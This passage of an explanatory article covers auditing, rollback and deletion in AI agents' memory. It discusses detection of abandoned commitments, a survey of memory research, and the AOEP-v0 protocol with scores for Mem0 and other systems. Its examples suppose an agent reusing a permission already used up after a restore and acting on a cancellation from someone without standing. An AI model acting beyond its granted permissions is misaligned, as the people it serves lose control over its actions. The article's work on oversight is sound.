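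After each action, their software estimates how far the debtor still is from the goal. It also tracks landmarks, which are facts that must be true at some point in every plan that works. In their example, a truck and a plane have to move a box between two cities, so the box must at some point be at the first city's airport. Driving the box away from that airport is probably a wasted step. If the number of wasted steps passes a threshold, the software marks the commitment as abandoned. A higher threshold allows for inefficiency and for work on other goals.

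The method detected abandonment in nearly all the test cases, which came from standard planning problems. But it assumes that the observer can see every action, knows the goal, and has a formal model of what each action does. Ana's agent works for her on many things at once, so most of its actions would look wasted if judged only by progress on the chairs. The guest list is even harder to check, because an agent that is correctly waiting for registration to close behaves the same way as one that has forgotten the request.

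Landmarks could still be useful without the rest of the method. Every successful plan for the chairs includes placing an order, so the software could warn Ana on 8 March if the log contained no order. For the guest list, the software could check that the agent still had a scheduled job or some other way to learn that registration had closed.

### What memory research has tested

Few studies of agent memory deal with auditing or repair. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works by the stages of handling stored information they covered, counting some works under several stages. They found 269 works on retrieving information and 200 on writing it, but 88 on auditing, 66 on forgetting and 27 on rollback, which means reversing changes and the decisions that depended on them. Only 72 dealt with who or what authorises stored information to influence an action.

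None of the 435 works in the corpus reported how often recovery succeeded after a record had become corrupted, or what resources it took. The corpus is incomplete, but the researchers searched specifically for work on rollback and similar topics, so it should overrepresent such work.

AOEP-v0 (the Always-On Evaluation Protocol) is a small test designed to measure what ordinary memory tests miss. In one episode, a user sets a billing value, the system restarts and receives the same instruction twice, a collaborator proposes another value, and the owner asks for the value to be deleted. The system then answers neutral questions and is judged on whether those answers show that it handled the events correctly, not on its own claim to have followed the rules.

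The protocol gives two scores. One counts actions the system must take, such as recording a deletion, reporting a revoked permission, pointing out a conflict or logging a rollback. The other counts things that must not happen, such as revealing a deleted value. A single score would overrate a system that stores nothing, because it can't reveal anything.

| System | Duties performed (of 15) | Prohibitions respected (of 41) |
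|---|---|---|
| Reference program that applies the protocol's rules | 15 | 41 |
| No memory | 0 | 41 |
| Three systems that store the original text | 7 each | 40 each |
| Imitation of Mem0, which extracts short facts from the text | 4 | 38 |
| Mem0 itself, in one local set-up | 3 | 36 |

The three text-storing systems retrieved information in different ways but got the same score. They could usually identify deleted values, but they kept no explicit record of things like current permissions. Extracting facts seems to have made the problem worse by discarding some of the structure.

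The reference program's perfect score shows only that the duties can be met, since the researchers wrote the program to follow their own rules. They used small language models to answer the questions, and they didn't test whether adding the missing fields to Mem0 would close the gap. The test checks whether a system logs a rollback, but not whether the rollback repairs the damage.

### Deleting private data and undoing actions

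The first comparison in an audit uses original messages, some of which Ben and others may not have expected anyone to review. A log that nobody can alter makes an audit more trustworthy but also makes private information harder to remove. Ding and colleagues point out that requests to be forgotten can't be met if a ledger blocks all revisions. Even if deletion is possible, copies may remain in summaries, search indexes and other agents' memories.

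One compromise is to keep the private text in a separate store that allows deletion, and only the date, the status change and an identifier for the sender in the permanent log. After a deletion, an auditor could still see that somebody without standing had cancelled a task. But they could no longer check whether the message was a cancellation, so Ana might want to settle any open disputes before deleting the message.

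Finding a mistake in the ledger doesn't undo what the agent did because of it. If the agent ordered 40 extra chairs, Ana can correct the entry, but the supplier will still deliver the chairs. Cancelling the order is a new task, which should stay open until the supplier confirms it. If the agent sent the guest list to the wrong person, the disclosure can't be undone, and the new task might be to tell the guests.

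Restoring an old copy of the ledger to fix a mistake can lead the agent to repeat actions. Suppose Ana discovers on 9 March that the agent mishandled Ben's message, and she restores the copy from 4 March. That copy doesn't include the order placed on 5 March, so the agent may order another 60 chairs. Ding and colleagues warn that an agent restored from a saved state may also reuse a permission it has already used up. Ana should instead add a correction to the current ledger, which leaves the order and its receipt in place.
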